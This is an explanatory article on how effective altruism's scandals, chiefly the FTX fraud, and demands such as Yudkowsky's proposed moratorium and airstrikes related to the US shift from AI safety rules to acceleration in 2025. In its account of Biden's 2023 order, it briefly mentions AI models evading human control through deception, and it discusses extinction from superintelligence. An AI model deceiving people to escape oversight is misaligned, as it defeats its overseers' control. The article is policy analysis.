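# The backlash against effective-altruist AI safety advocacy and its effect on US policy

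## Effective altruism, AI safety and the policy turn of 2025

Effective altruism (EA) is a philanthropic movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It grew out of work on global poverty in the late 2000s, and reducing the danger from advanced artificial intelligence later became one of its main causes. Donors in or close to the movement have funded much of the AI safety advocacy in the United States, which tries to persuade governments to reduce severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Since 2022, that connection has brought advocates scandals, hostile reporting and political attacks. In 2025, the US government shifted from managing the risks of advanced AI to speeding up its development. People disagree about whether the damage to EA's reputation contributed much to that change.

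### From malaria nets to AI

An AFP explainer in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, traces EA to a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people agree that they should save a drowning child even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that they should also give up larger comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with their money. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can to encourage people to give at least 10% of their income to fighting global poverty.

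These early causes had measurable results. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (October 2022) reports that, by GiveWell's own figures, the group directed over $187 million to malaria nets and medication in 2021 and saved more than 36,000 lives. That comes to about $5,200 per life saved.

Longtermism, a view common in EA, holds that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. It applies Singer's argument about distance to time. Suppose that a trillion people will eventually live if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth a million lives in expectation, and a donor would have to spend about $5.2 billion on nets to match it. This comparison holds only if merely possible people count as much as living ones and the donor has some way of knowing that a grant changes the probability at all. Philosophers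 argue about the first condition. The second is the practical weakness, because nobody can measure a research grant's effect on the chance of extinction the way a charity can count nets.

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* lists several threats to humanity's future, including biological weapons, nuclear war and AI systems that seek power. EA took its concern about AI from related thinkers and groups. Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, had studied threats to humanity as a whole, and what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley had done early work on the long-term impact of AI. Another source was rationalism, an online community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who began arguing in the 2000s that an AI far more intelligent than people might kill everyone. AFP describes EA and rationalism as overlapping heavily in members and ideas.

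A person does not have to be a longtermist to worry about AI. Someone who thinks there is a serious chance that AI will kill people alive today has reason enough to want precautions, even without a view on future generations.

### The funders

The main funder was Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By October 2022, according to MIT Technology Review, it had put $260 million into addressing "potential risks from advanced AI". Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave to MIRI and cofounded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

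Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly a third large source of funding. He set up the FTX Future Fund in 2022, and by June it had made 262 grants and investments, some of them for AI. FTX collapsed that November, and in 2024 a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Some donors to AI safety were not effective altruists. MIRI's donors also included Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, and the Thiel Foundation.

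EA already had a reputation problem in politics before the fraud at FTX was exposed, and its money looked odd to some voters. A political action committee that Bankman-Fried established spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in a 2022 Democratic primary for Congress in Oregon. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", and he lost. Flynn campaigned on economic growth and pandemic preparedness, so his loss doesn't show what voters think about AI.

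### Who counts as EA

In political arguments, people use "EA" to refer to at least four groups, and much of the confusion in the later disputes arises because they switch between these meanings.

Members take part in the movement and accept its name, as MacAskill and Ord do and Bankman-Fried vocally did. Even this group has no clear boundary. Giving What We Can, for example, lists the people who take its pledge but sets no giving requirement for being listed.

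Taking a grant from an EA donor doesn't commit an organisation or researcher to the donor's philosophy. The FTX Future Fund, for example, paid an academic at Brown to study long-term economic growth. Luke Kemp, a researcher at the Cambridge centre that Tallinn cofounded, wrote a critique of the field in 2021 with his colleague Carla Zoe Cremer. Kemp was free to dissent, but he has complained that a few key funders shape the field's thinking by selecting, consciously or not, for the ideas that suit them.

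Other people have past or personal ties to EA. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says he is not part of EA. But Karnofsky was once his roommate and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, who cofounded Anthropic with her brother, and Bankman-Fried was an early investor in the company. These ties are compatible with Amodei's statement, so critics who stress them and defenders who cite his denial can both be accurate.

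Finally, some people want AI safety rules and have no tie to EA. Likely examples are the Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee whose bills would have put safety and transparency requirements on AI companies. Trump officials pressed lawmakers there to weaken or drop the bills, according to an Axios report cited in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The bills alone don't show that those legislators are effective altruists. This group matters more than its size suggests because it is something like a control group. If officials turned on advocates because of their ties to EA, people without those ties should have fared better.

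### The policy turn, step by step

Apart from the Biden order that opens the list, the steps fall within eleven months of 2025. US government pages confirm each of them.

- 30 October 2023. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 actions, by the count that Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, made for the Congressional Research Service. It also told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release.
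- 20 January 2025. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. It was the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
- 23 January 2025. Trump signed a replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, whose text is in the Federal Register (2025). He made "global AI dominance" the aim of policy, told officials to review everything done under Biden's order, and asked for an action plan within 180 days.
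- 11 February 2025. Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, on the date in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, he said in the transcript that opens The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The government's own account, VOA's *The U.S. Will Continue To Be the 'Gold Standard' in AI*, has his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off".
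- 3 June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation.
- 23 July 2025. The administration released its AI Action Plan, on the date in a White House news listing. The White House's *AI Action Plan* page gives the plan three pillars: faster innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security.
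- 11 December 2025. Trump signed an order against state AI laws, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. He also asked for a draft law on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, with exceptions that include child safety.

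Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, although in the December order he credits his order of 23 January with the revocation. A presidential letter to the Speaker of the House in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms the earlier date.

A draft of the December order leaked on 20 November, as Congress was again failing to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). So Trump was using executive power to get part of what Congress had refused to pass.

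Biden's order covered much more than EA's concerns, so it should not be read as an EA document, nor its revocation as a verdict on EA. Safety and security came first among its eight principles, but the others covered workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, among other subjects. The part nearest to EA's concerns is a definition of AI models that pose a serious risk to security or public health. It gives three examples of that risk: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Trump revoked the whole order through another that opens with complaints about diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy.

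The turn was also less complete than Vance's speech suggests. CAISI kept the job of testing AI models for dangers to national security, under voluntary agreements with companies, and the Action Plan gave it similar work on cyberattacks and weapons, as the law firm O'Melveny noted. MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, described the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. That seems mostly right, but the Commerce Department told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This list includes two of the three dangers in Biden's definition in some form and omits loss of human control. "Such as" leaves room for it, so the omission only hints at a change in priorities, though loss of control is the danger that people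 most associate with EA.

### Three views of the cause

On the credibility view, EA's scandals and conduct lowered advocates' standing with officials, which helped cause the policy turn. The mechanism is plausible because officials cannot check a forecast of human extinction and have to judge it partly by who is making it and who funds them. If the same few donors fund the research, the advocacy groups and even some of the staff in Washington, one fraud can discredit all three.

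The pretext view is that officials and firms wanted the turn for other reasons and used EA as an excuse. There were other plausible reasons, since a new president was undoing his predecessor's work wholesale, companies were investing enormous sums, and both parties worried about China. *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology* (Smith, 2026) attributes the administration's approach to three beliefs: that technology is neutral, that markets judge fairly, and that AI progress is inevitable, so the only question is whether America wins. EA is not part of Smith's explanation. She is a critic who wants stronger rules on bias, and she doesn't test her explanation against rivals, so her essay shows that the policy can be explained without EA, but not that EA played no part.

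An intermediate view is that the election set the direction of a policy shift that was already coming, and EA's scandals affected its tone, speed and choice of targets.

The views lead to different expectations:

| | Timing | Officials' stated reasons | Advocates with no EA tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility view | Officials cool towards advocates after scandals, including officials who used to listen | Distrust of EA's money, people or judgement, in private as well as in public | They keep more influence, unless officials can't tell them apart from EA |
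| Pretext view | Policy follows elections and commercial interests, whenever the scandals fall | Growth, rivalry with China and ideology; EA appears late, as a label for opponents | They lose just as badly, and opponents call them EA anyway |
| Intermediate view | The election changes the direction; scandals change the pace or severity | Other reasons come first, with EA added in particular fights | They lose the main fights but get a better hearing on details |

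Timing is hard to use as a test of whether the advocates lost influence because they lost credibility. Biden signed his executive order on AI, the biggest federal step towards AI safety, almost a year after the biggest scandal, the collapse of FTX. That is awkward for a simple version of the credibility explanation, but a defender can reply that reputations decay slowly or that later events did more harm. Nearly everything changed at once when Trump took office, so the timing of later policy changes cannot distinguish between officials losing trust in the advocates and new officials arriving who had never trusted them. The useful evidence has to come from 2023 and 2024, or from officials who stayed in their posts throughout.

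Politicians' stated reasons are weak evidence for or against the view that distrust of EA shaped policy. Trump does not mention EA in any of the three orders above, but a president who privately distrusted a group of donors would be unlikely to say so in a legal document. A politician who attacks EA in public may only be using it as a convenient label for other objections. One objection that requires no view of EA is regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve established firms. Vance raised it in Paris when he suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

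The administration also targeted causes whose advocates had no EA tie, which is probably the best evidence of how much EA's reputation mattered. The only state law that Trump named in the December order was Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which concerns bias in areas such as hiring, lending and health care, not the catastrophic risks that EA focuses on. FedScoop reported that a senior official called diversity programmes the "main" target of the July 2025 rules on which AI systems the government may buy. These cases suggest that EA's reputation was not the main driver, though it may still have made things worse for safety rules in particular.

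The intermediate view is also hard to test, because it is consistent with almost any finding. It is worth holding only if its supporters can point to a decision that would have gone differently, or come later, without the scandals.

Events in 2026 complicate all three. After Anthropic's model Claude Mythos proved very good at finding ways to break into software, Trump officials began to discuss government review of new models before release, which was close to the idea they had scrapped. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, treated this as a vindication of the safety advocates. Officials moved because of what the model could do, even though EA's reputation had not recovered, and that supports the idea that reputation was never the main obstacle. But officials may also disbelieve discredited advocates until they see the danger themselves, in which case the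 scandals led them to ignore the warnings for a year or so.

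## The FTX collapse, November 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017 and the exchange FTX in 2019. Customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrency on FTX, so the exchange held billions of dollars of their money. Bankman-Fried falsely told them that he kept it separate from his companies' own funds.

The Southern District of New York's *Superseding Indictment* (February 2023) describes how the fraud worked. Customers who wanted to deposit dollars often wired them to bank accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent the money. FTX normally sold off a customer's holdings once their debts exceeded their collateral, but its code secretly exempted Alameda. Alameda could go on borrowing up to a limit that eventually reached about $65 billion, so in practice it could take whatever other customers had deposited.

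In November 2022 the trade outlet CoinDesk published an Alameda balance sheet (Fortune, 2024). Alameda seemed to depend heavily on FTT, a token that FTX itself had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. On 11 November Bankman-Fried resigned, and FTX and about a hundred related entities filed for bankruptcy. A jury later convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said he stole over $8 billion from customers and took another $3 billion from investors and lenders (*Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*).

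### Earning to give

Bankman-Fried had presented his fortune as a means to charity. Effective altruists call this "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income, because the money can do more good than the donor's own labour. On paper he was the strategy's greatest success. Forbes put his net worth at $26 billion before he turned 30, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Dem Megadonor Sam Bankman-Fried Gets 25 Years in FTX Fraud Case*.

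The idea doesn't permit theft, but it can weaken a person's reasons for caution. Someone who earns for himself has little use for a second billion, so he has reason to protect the first, while a donor who thinks the second would save as many lives as the first has reason to keep taking risks to get it. If he also judges actions only by their consequences, he may persuade himself that a lie is worth telling. The obvious reply is that he has miscalculated, since exposure destroys the donations and the trust that other donors and charities rely on.

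It isn't clear that Bankman-Fried reasoned this way. A hostile 2026 essay in The New Republic cites an exchange he had with a journalist after the collapse as an admission that his altruism was a cover for seeking wealth and power. If so, EA gave him a good reputation but not a motive for fraud. The philosophy would then not be to blame for the fraud, though the leaders who vouched for him could still be faulted for doing so.

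### What he bought

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with a team of four that included MacAskill. In its launch post, the fund named Bankman-Fried as its parent foundation's main funder. It planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry.

The Future Fund spent quickly. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) put its grants and investments to date at about $132 million, including $20 million for AI, compared with $30 million for preventing and surviving biological and other catastrophes and $34 million for EA itself. The fund let more than 100 people, whom it did not name publicly, recommend grants from budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and it usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

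Most of the AI examples in the update are research or training, such as $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematician's group and up to $490,000 for a student summer programme. One grant, $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists for two people to work on AI policy and skilled immigration for three years, is closer to advocacy. So only a small part of the fund's AI money seems to have been for influencing government.

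Bankman-Fried's largest AI-related outlay was an investment of about $500 million in Anthropic, then a young company, in 2022. That was nearly four times what the Future Fund had committed to all causes by June. Prosecutors traced the money for his venture investments to Alameda and, through it, to FTX's customers. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 to help repay creditors. The stake gave later critics a direct link between the fraud and a leading AI company, although Anthropic had only received the money.

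The political money was larger than the Future Fund's AI grants, and most of it had little to do with AI. Roll Call's *Bankman-Fried used customer funds for campaign largesse, charges say* (2023) gives the totals that three FTX executives reported to the Federal Election Commission for 2021 and 2022:

| Donor | Reported donations | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Bankman-Fried | $39.9 million | Publicly a Democratic donor |
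| Ryan Salame | at least $23.7 million | Nearly all to support Republicans |
| Nishad Singh | $8.3 million | Favoured Democrats |

Prosecutors put political contributions before the 2022 election higher, at over $100 million, in the August 2023 version of the Southern District of New York's *Superseding Indictment* (2023). The reported totals may be lower partly because some groups do not have to disclose their donors. Bankman-Fried later claimed to have given through such groups, according to Fortune (2024).

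Bankman-Fried used the other two executives to hide where the money came from. Alameda wired it to their personal accounts, and they donated it in their own names. Prosecutors counted over 300 unlawful contributions of this or a related kind. None of his seven convictions was for a campaign finance offence. Salame pleaded guilty to one and was sentenced to 90 months in prison for that and a second crime (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*).

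Prosecutors mainly pointed to cryptocurrency regulation as what Bankman-Fried wanted from Congress, though they also mentioned his "personal agenda". Pandemic preparedness was part of that agenda. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days reported that Becca Balint, a Democratic candidate for the House, met his brother Gabe in 2022. Her website then added detailed language on pandemics, nearly identical to that of two Chicago-area candidates whom Protect Our Future, a Bankman-Fried political committee, was funding. An EA cause seems to have entered campaigns along with the money, but it was pandemics rather than AI, as it had been with Carrick Flynn in Oregon.

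### The immediate losses

The Future Fund shut down in November 2022. Some organisations lost grants they were counting on, and Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for help, as Stern recorded in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. FTX's new managers also asked charities, candidates and party committees to repay donations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023).

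Other donors mostly kept giving. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), a round-up by people inside the movement, drew on the impressions of fundraisers, who thought the loss of FTX's own donations was by far the biggest effect. A couple of significant donors had become more cautious about funding EA community-building, while a few gave more to fill the gap. Fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. This evidence is anecdotal, and fundraisers have reasons to sound optimistic, but AI safety did not run out of money.

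It did come to depend more on Open Philanthropy, which made it easier to portray the whole field as one donor's project.

### Attitudes inside the movement

In December 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to EA, surveyed the movement with the Centre for Effective Altruism. *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, based on 1,312 responses, found that average satisfaction with the community was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than respondents recalled it being before the crisis. Such recollections are unreliable, but satisfaction also fell over time in the annual EA survey, which was already running when FTX failed.

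The damage was mostly to trust in people and institutions:

- 58% agreed that the crisis had given them concerns about EA's central organisations.
- 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's leaders or public figures.
- 25% had new concerns about EA's principles, while 66% did not.
- 38% were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public.

The survey probably understates the damage, because people who quit in disgust were unlikely to fill it in. A year later, satisfaction had fallen further, from 6.99 just after the collapse to 6.77 (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024, *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*).

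The 38% matters most for politics. If advocates play down a connection because it has become embarrassing, a reporter who later finds it can present it as something they hid. The survey doesn't show how many respondents worked in policy or acted on the feeling, so this is only a plausible link between FTX and the later exposés.

### Attitudes outside it

Most Americans had no opinion of EA for the collapse to change. The 2023 round-up cites a survey of students, conducted between November 2022 and February 2023, in which 233 respondents had encountered EA. Only 13 of them mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA meant or where they had heard of it.

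Rethink Priorities later ran two national surveys. *Pulse 2024* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) surveyed 4,890 adults between July and September 2024, and a repeat surveyed about 5,600 between February and April 2025. Many people claim to know any plausible phrase, and 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which was made up for the research. The researchers therefore asked people who claimed to understand EA to explain it, and judged the answers by a looser and a stricter standard.

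| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have heard of EA | 12% | 12% |
| Seemed to know what it was, by the looser standard | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Claimed to have heard of FTX | 19% | 16% |
| Claimed to have heard of Bankman-Fried | 22% | 20% |
| Liked a short description of EA, among people new to it | 64% | 57% |
| The same, Democrats only | 73% | 67% |
| The same, Republicans only | 59% | 50% |

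Bankman-Fried was far better known than effective altruism, the movement he claimed to serve. In 2024 nine respondents alluded to FTX when explaining EA, and all nine viewed EA negatively. Only 39 people met the stricter standard, and these nine gave more than half of the group's negative responses. In 2025, people who knew of both EA and FTX rated EA lower than those who knew only of EA (4.4 against 5.6 by the stricter standard). The gap is statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that FTX caused the lower ratings, since people who follow financial scandals may differ in other ways.

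FTX is a poor explanation for the fall among Republicans, because these respondents had not heard of EA and were reacting to a few sentences about evidence, charity, factory farming and risks such as AI. Their opinion of those ideas fell within a few months around Trump's return to office, which shows that opinion of EA's ideas could fall for reasons other than Bankman-Fried. The change was small and Democrats moved the same way, so it supports only limited conclusions.

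### Washington after the collapse

The credibility view is about officials, and the surveys provide little evidence about them. A congressional aide who works on technology is much more likely than the average adult to know what EA is, and national samples include too few such people to study.

Roll Call found that FTX's executives and staff had supported more than 40% of the members of the Congress that took office in January 2023, including through outside spending on their campaigns. CoinDesk counted only direct donations from the top executives and found that one member in three had received them, according to Fortune (2023). The scandal therefore affected many lawmakers personally and gave them good reason to avoid anything connected with it.

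Policymakers encountered the FTX collapse as a story about cryptocurrency and campaign finance. Fortune described Bankman-Fried as a frequent presence on Capitol Hill who was advancing legislation to suit the crypto industry, and whose fall left a vacuum of influence. Prosecutors were still bringing campaign finance charges in August 2024, when they charged the girlfriend of a former FTX executive. Politicians who gave up FTX donations were giving up stolen money, and would have had to do so whatever the donor thought about AI. Among EA's causes, pandemic preparedness probably lost the most access, because Bankman-Fried had spent his political money on it.

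Some testimony suggests that the damage spread further. The 2023 round-up mentions claims that people in policy were "unusually spooked by FTX" and calls them plausible, though one author suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. The claims are second-hand, and they don't show whether the people spooked were officials or advocates worried about what officials thought. A statement before 2025 from a lawmaker or senior aide that FTX had put them off AI safety groups would be much stronger evidence. Whatever distrust there was did not stop the Biden administration from acting on AI in 2023. If the harm came later, the best evidence would come from officials whose doubts began with FTX and grew, rather than from officials who first brought it up when they were already opponents.

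### The name as an argument

EA's critics kept using Bankman-Fried's name against the movement after the direct losses were over. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, did so in 2025, as did a White House memo in 2026. Public recognition of FTX and its founder had fallen between the two Rethink surveys, so these critics were not simply responding to growing public anger.

Bankman-Fried's public reputation as a Democratic donor was only partly accurate. The Free Beacon called him a "Dem Megadonor" in its headline, but about a third of the three executives' reported donations supported Republicans, through Salame. Prosecutors wrote that Bankman-Fried did not want his name publicly attached to Republican candidates. The fraud therefore helped make the scandal look purely Democratic.

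Bankman-Fried's belief in AI safety rules is, by itself, a weak argument against them. A stronger one is that EA's leaders worked closely with him and lent him their reputation without seeing what he was doing, yet they ask governments to trust their judgement about dangers that are much harder to assess than one donor. He also deceived professional investors, lenders and auditors, so EA was not alone in missing the fraud, though its leaders, unlike the investors, had held him up as a moral example.

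The movement's leaders now treat FTX as a setback they have recovered from. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York that October. Critics still bring up FTX, including some who do not side with the administration. The New Republic's essay, which attacks Trump's allies in technology as well as EA, also begins with Bankman-Fried.

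## Calls to halt or license AI development, 2023 to 2026

FTX gave critics a reason to distrust EA's money. Critics also say safety advocates caused the backlash by asking for too much, from a six-month pause to a worldwide ban backed by force. If that is right, officials who were open to modest rules should have become less open to them after hearing the drastic proposals.

### The pause letter

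In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute also wanted new regulators, audits, liability for harm and tracking of large computing clusters. Most of these requests were fairly ordinary.

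Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The institute had ties to EA through Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder, and through grants from Open Philanthropy. The signatories were a much wider group that included Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, according to The Decoder. The list eventually reached 31,810 names, though pranksters added some false ones early on, after the letter leaked.

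The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4", though the institute later suggested measuring it by the amount of computation used in training. No leading lab paused, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year. That made it easy to see the proposed pause as a way for rivals to catch up.

### Yudkowsky's essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. He explained why later that month in a Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that people had worked on AI for more than 60 years, and that making a superhuman system safe could take at least half as long. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the large computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and keep lowering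 the legal limit on the computing power used for training.

In a passage on enforcement that became notorious, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted governments to prioritize preventing extinction by AI over preventing a full nuclear exchange, reasoning that people would survive a nuclear war but nobody would survive a superhuman AI.

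This depends almost entirely on how likely the catastrophe is. One EA Forum reader wrote that the plan makes sense for someone who puts the chance of doom above 99%, as he thought Yudkowsky did, but is "absolutely insane" for someone who puts it below 20%. An official who accepts the lower figure may still want strict rules, but has no reason to risk a nuclear war for them.

Vice's headline, *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, reduced Yudkowsky's essay to its most alarming claim. It was close to what he had written, but it left out the treaty that the strikes he proposed were meant to enforce. The essay also came up at a White House press briefing.

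Effective altruists disagreed about the proposal. Some readers on the forum feared that it would cost them credibility with sympathizers who still wanted to use AI. Others were uneasy that a prominent figure was proposing pre-emptive strikes only months after FTX, when the movement was warning its members against drastic acts justified by a quick calculation. Defenders replied that arms control always relies on force in the end, and noted that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. But neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons, so those strikes are weak evidence of how China would respond.

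EA's main funder did not adopt the plan either. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on AI strategy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) that the world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was unsure about a partial pause. He favoured "responsible scaling policies", in which companies commit to stop if their models show certain dangerous abilities. Critics could truthfully connect Yudkowsky to EA money, because his institute, MIRI, had received Open Philanthropy grants, but any who took his essay for the funder's policy were wrong.

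### Licensing

A licensing system would let development continue with a regulator's permission, and the idea had mainstream support in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee in May that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed licences for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth group, published an open letter on licensing in October.

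The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, wrote a complete model bill in 2024. The bill would have sorted AI models into tiers, largely by the computing power used to train them, required a federal permit for the most powerful, and made some violations crimes. According to its director, Open Philanthropy declined to fund the group. Congress passed none of these proposals.

Open-source developers objected that such schemes would discourage them from publishing models. They release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and modify it, but they can't then recall the weights or monitor how people use them. A developer who might be prosecuted for a mistake therefore has a strong reason not to publish, while a large company can hire lawyers. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*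 (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. Developers raised similar fears about the penalties in California's SB 1047.

How fair the complaint is depends on the threshold. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would cost far more than a hobbyist or a university could afford. But thresholds can be lowered, and some advocates wanted much lower ones.

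Altman's support made licensing look more respectable, but also more like the regulatory capture that Vance later warned about in Paris. Licensing probably did more political damage by seeming self-interested than by seeming extreme.

### The treaty

Some advocates had drafted a treaty before the 2025 book. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of computing power that no state could exceed, and a separate "Danger Threshold" for regulation.

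In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that anyone who builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with anything like present methods will cause human extinction. The book's website has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which its drafters offer as an illustration, since they are not experts in international law. It has these main rules:

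- States ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³.
- Developers report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to a new international agency, which can refuse or halt them.
- Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other AI chips, move them to monitored sites. The chips cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.
- States restrict research that would make powerful AI easier to build.

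These limits are low. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a later version lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The ban would therefore start at less than a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. MIRI compares a 16-chip cluster to what a well-funded university lab might own, so this treaty would affect academics as well as a handful of companies.

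The proposed treaty retains the airstrikes proposed in 2023 as "Protective Actions". A state with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publicly explain its choice of target and stop once the threat has ended. These limits make the proposal more like ordinary arms control, but it would still allow attacks on countries that never signed.

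In November, MIRI's technical governance team published its own proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The agreement would start with only the United States and China. MIRI expects the two countries to reach it in stages, beginning by sharing information and setting up secure channels between officials.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Enforcement |
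|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Labs themselves, or governments if labs refused |
| Time essay, 2023 | All large training runs | Indefinitely | States, by airstrike if necessary |
| Licensing, 2023–24 | Advanced models without a licence | Until the developer qualifies | A US regulator |
| The book's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ operations | No fixed end | An international agency, and states by force as a last resort |

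People close to EA also criticised the book. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, concludes that the authors prove much less than they claim, although the reviewer agrees with about half of their case.

### Did the demands backfire?

The argument that advocates overreached is that officials judge them by what they propose. After one advocate talks about bombing data centres, another who only wants companies to report their safety tests seems to be asking for the first step towards bombing. People also stop believing repeated warnings if nothing terrible happens. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point in 2023, citing the boy who cried wolf.

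In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) makes nearly the opposite charge, that advocates are too persuasive. He argues that by telling technologists superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful, they helped inspire OpenAI and found early investors for DeepMind. If they now convince the US government, he expects it to build the technology for military use, as it did with earlier powerful inventions. He considers Yudkowsky's plan bad and impossible to carry out, but says it would at least help if its premises were true. Milder advocates, in his view, can't explain why "buying time" would lead to better decisions.

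Landau-Taylor's history is stronger than his forecast. The Trump administration did make AI dominance its aim in 2025, but Vance presented that as a rejection of the safety advocates' concerns. The government also left most development to private companies.

The dates weaken the simpler overreach argument. Biden signed his order seven months after the pause letter and the Time essay, so the most extreme demands did not stop the largest federal step. Trump then revoked testing and reporting rules that were far milder than anything Yudkowsky wanted. If officials had objected only to extreme demands, the mild rules should have been the easiest to keep. A defender of the argument can say that the extreme demands had discredited the mild ones by then.

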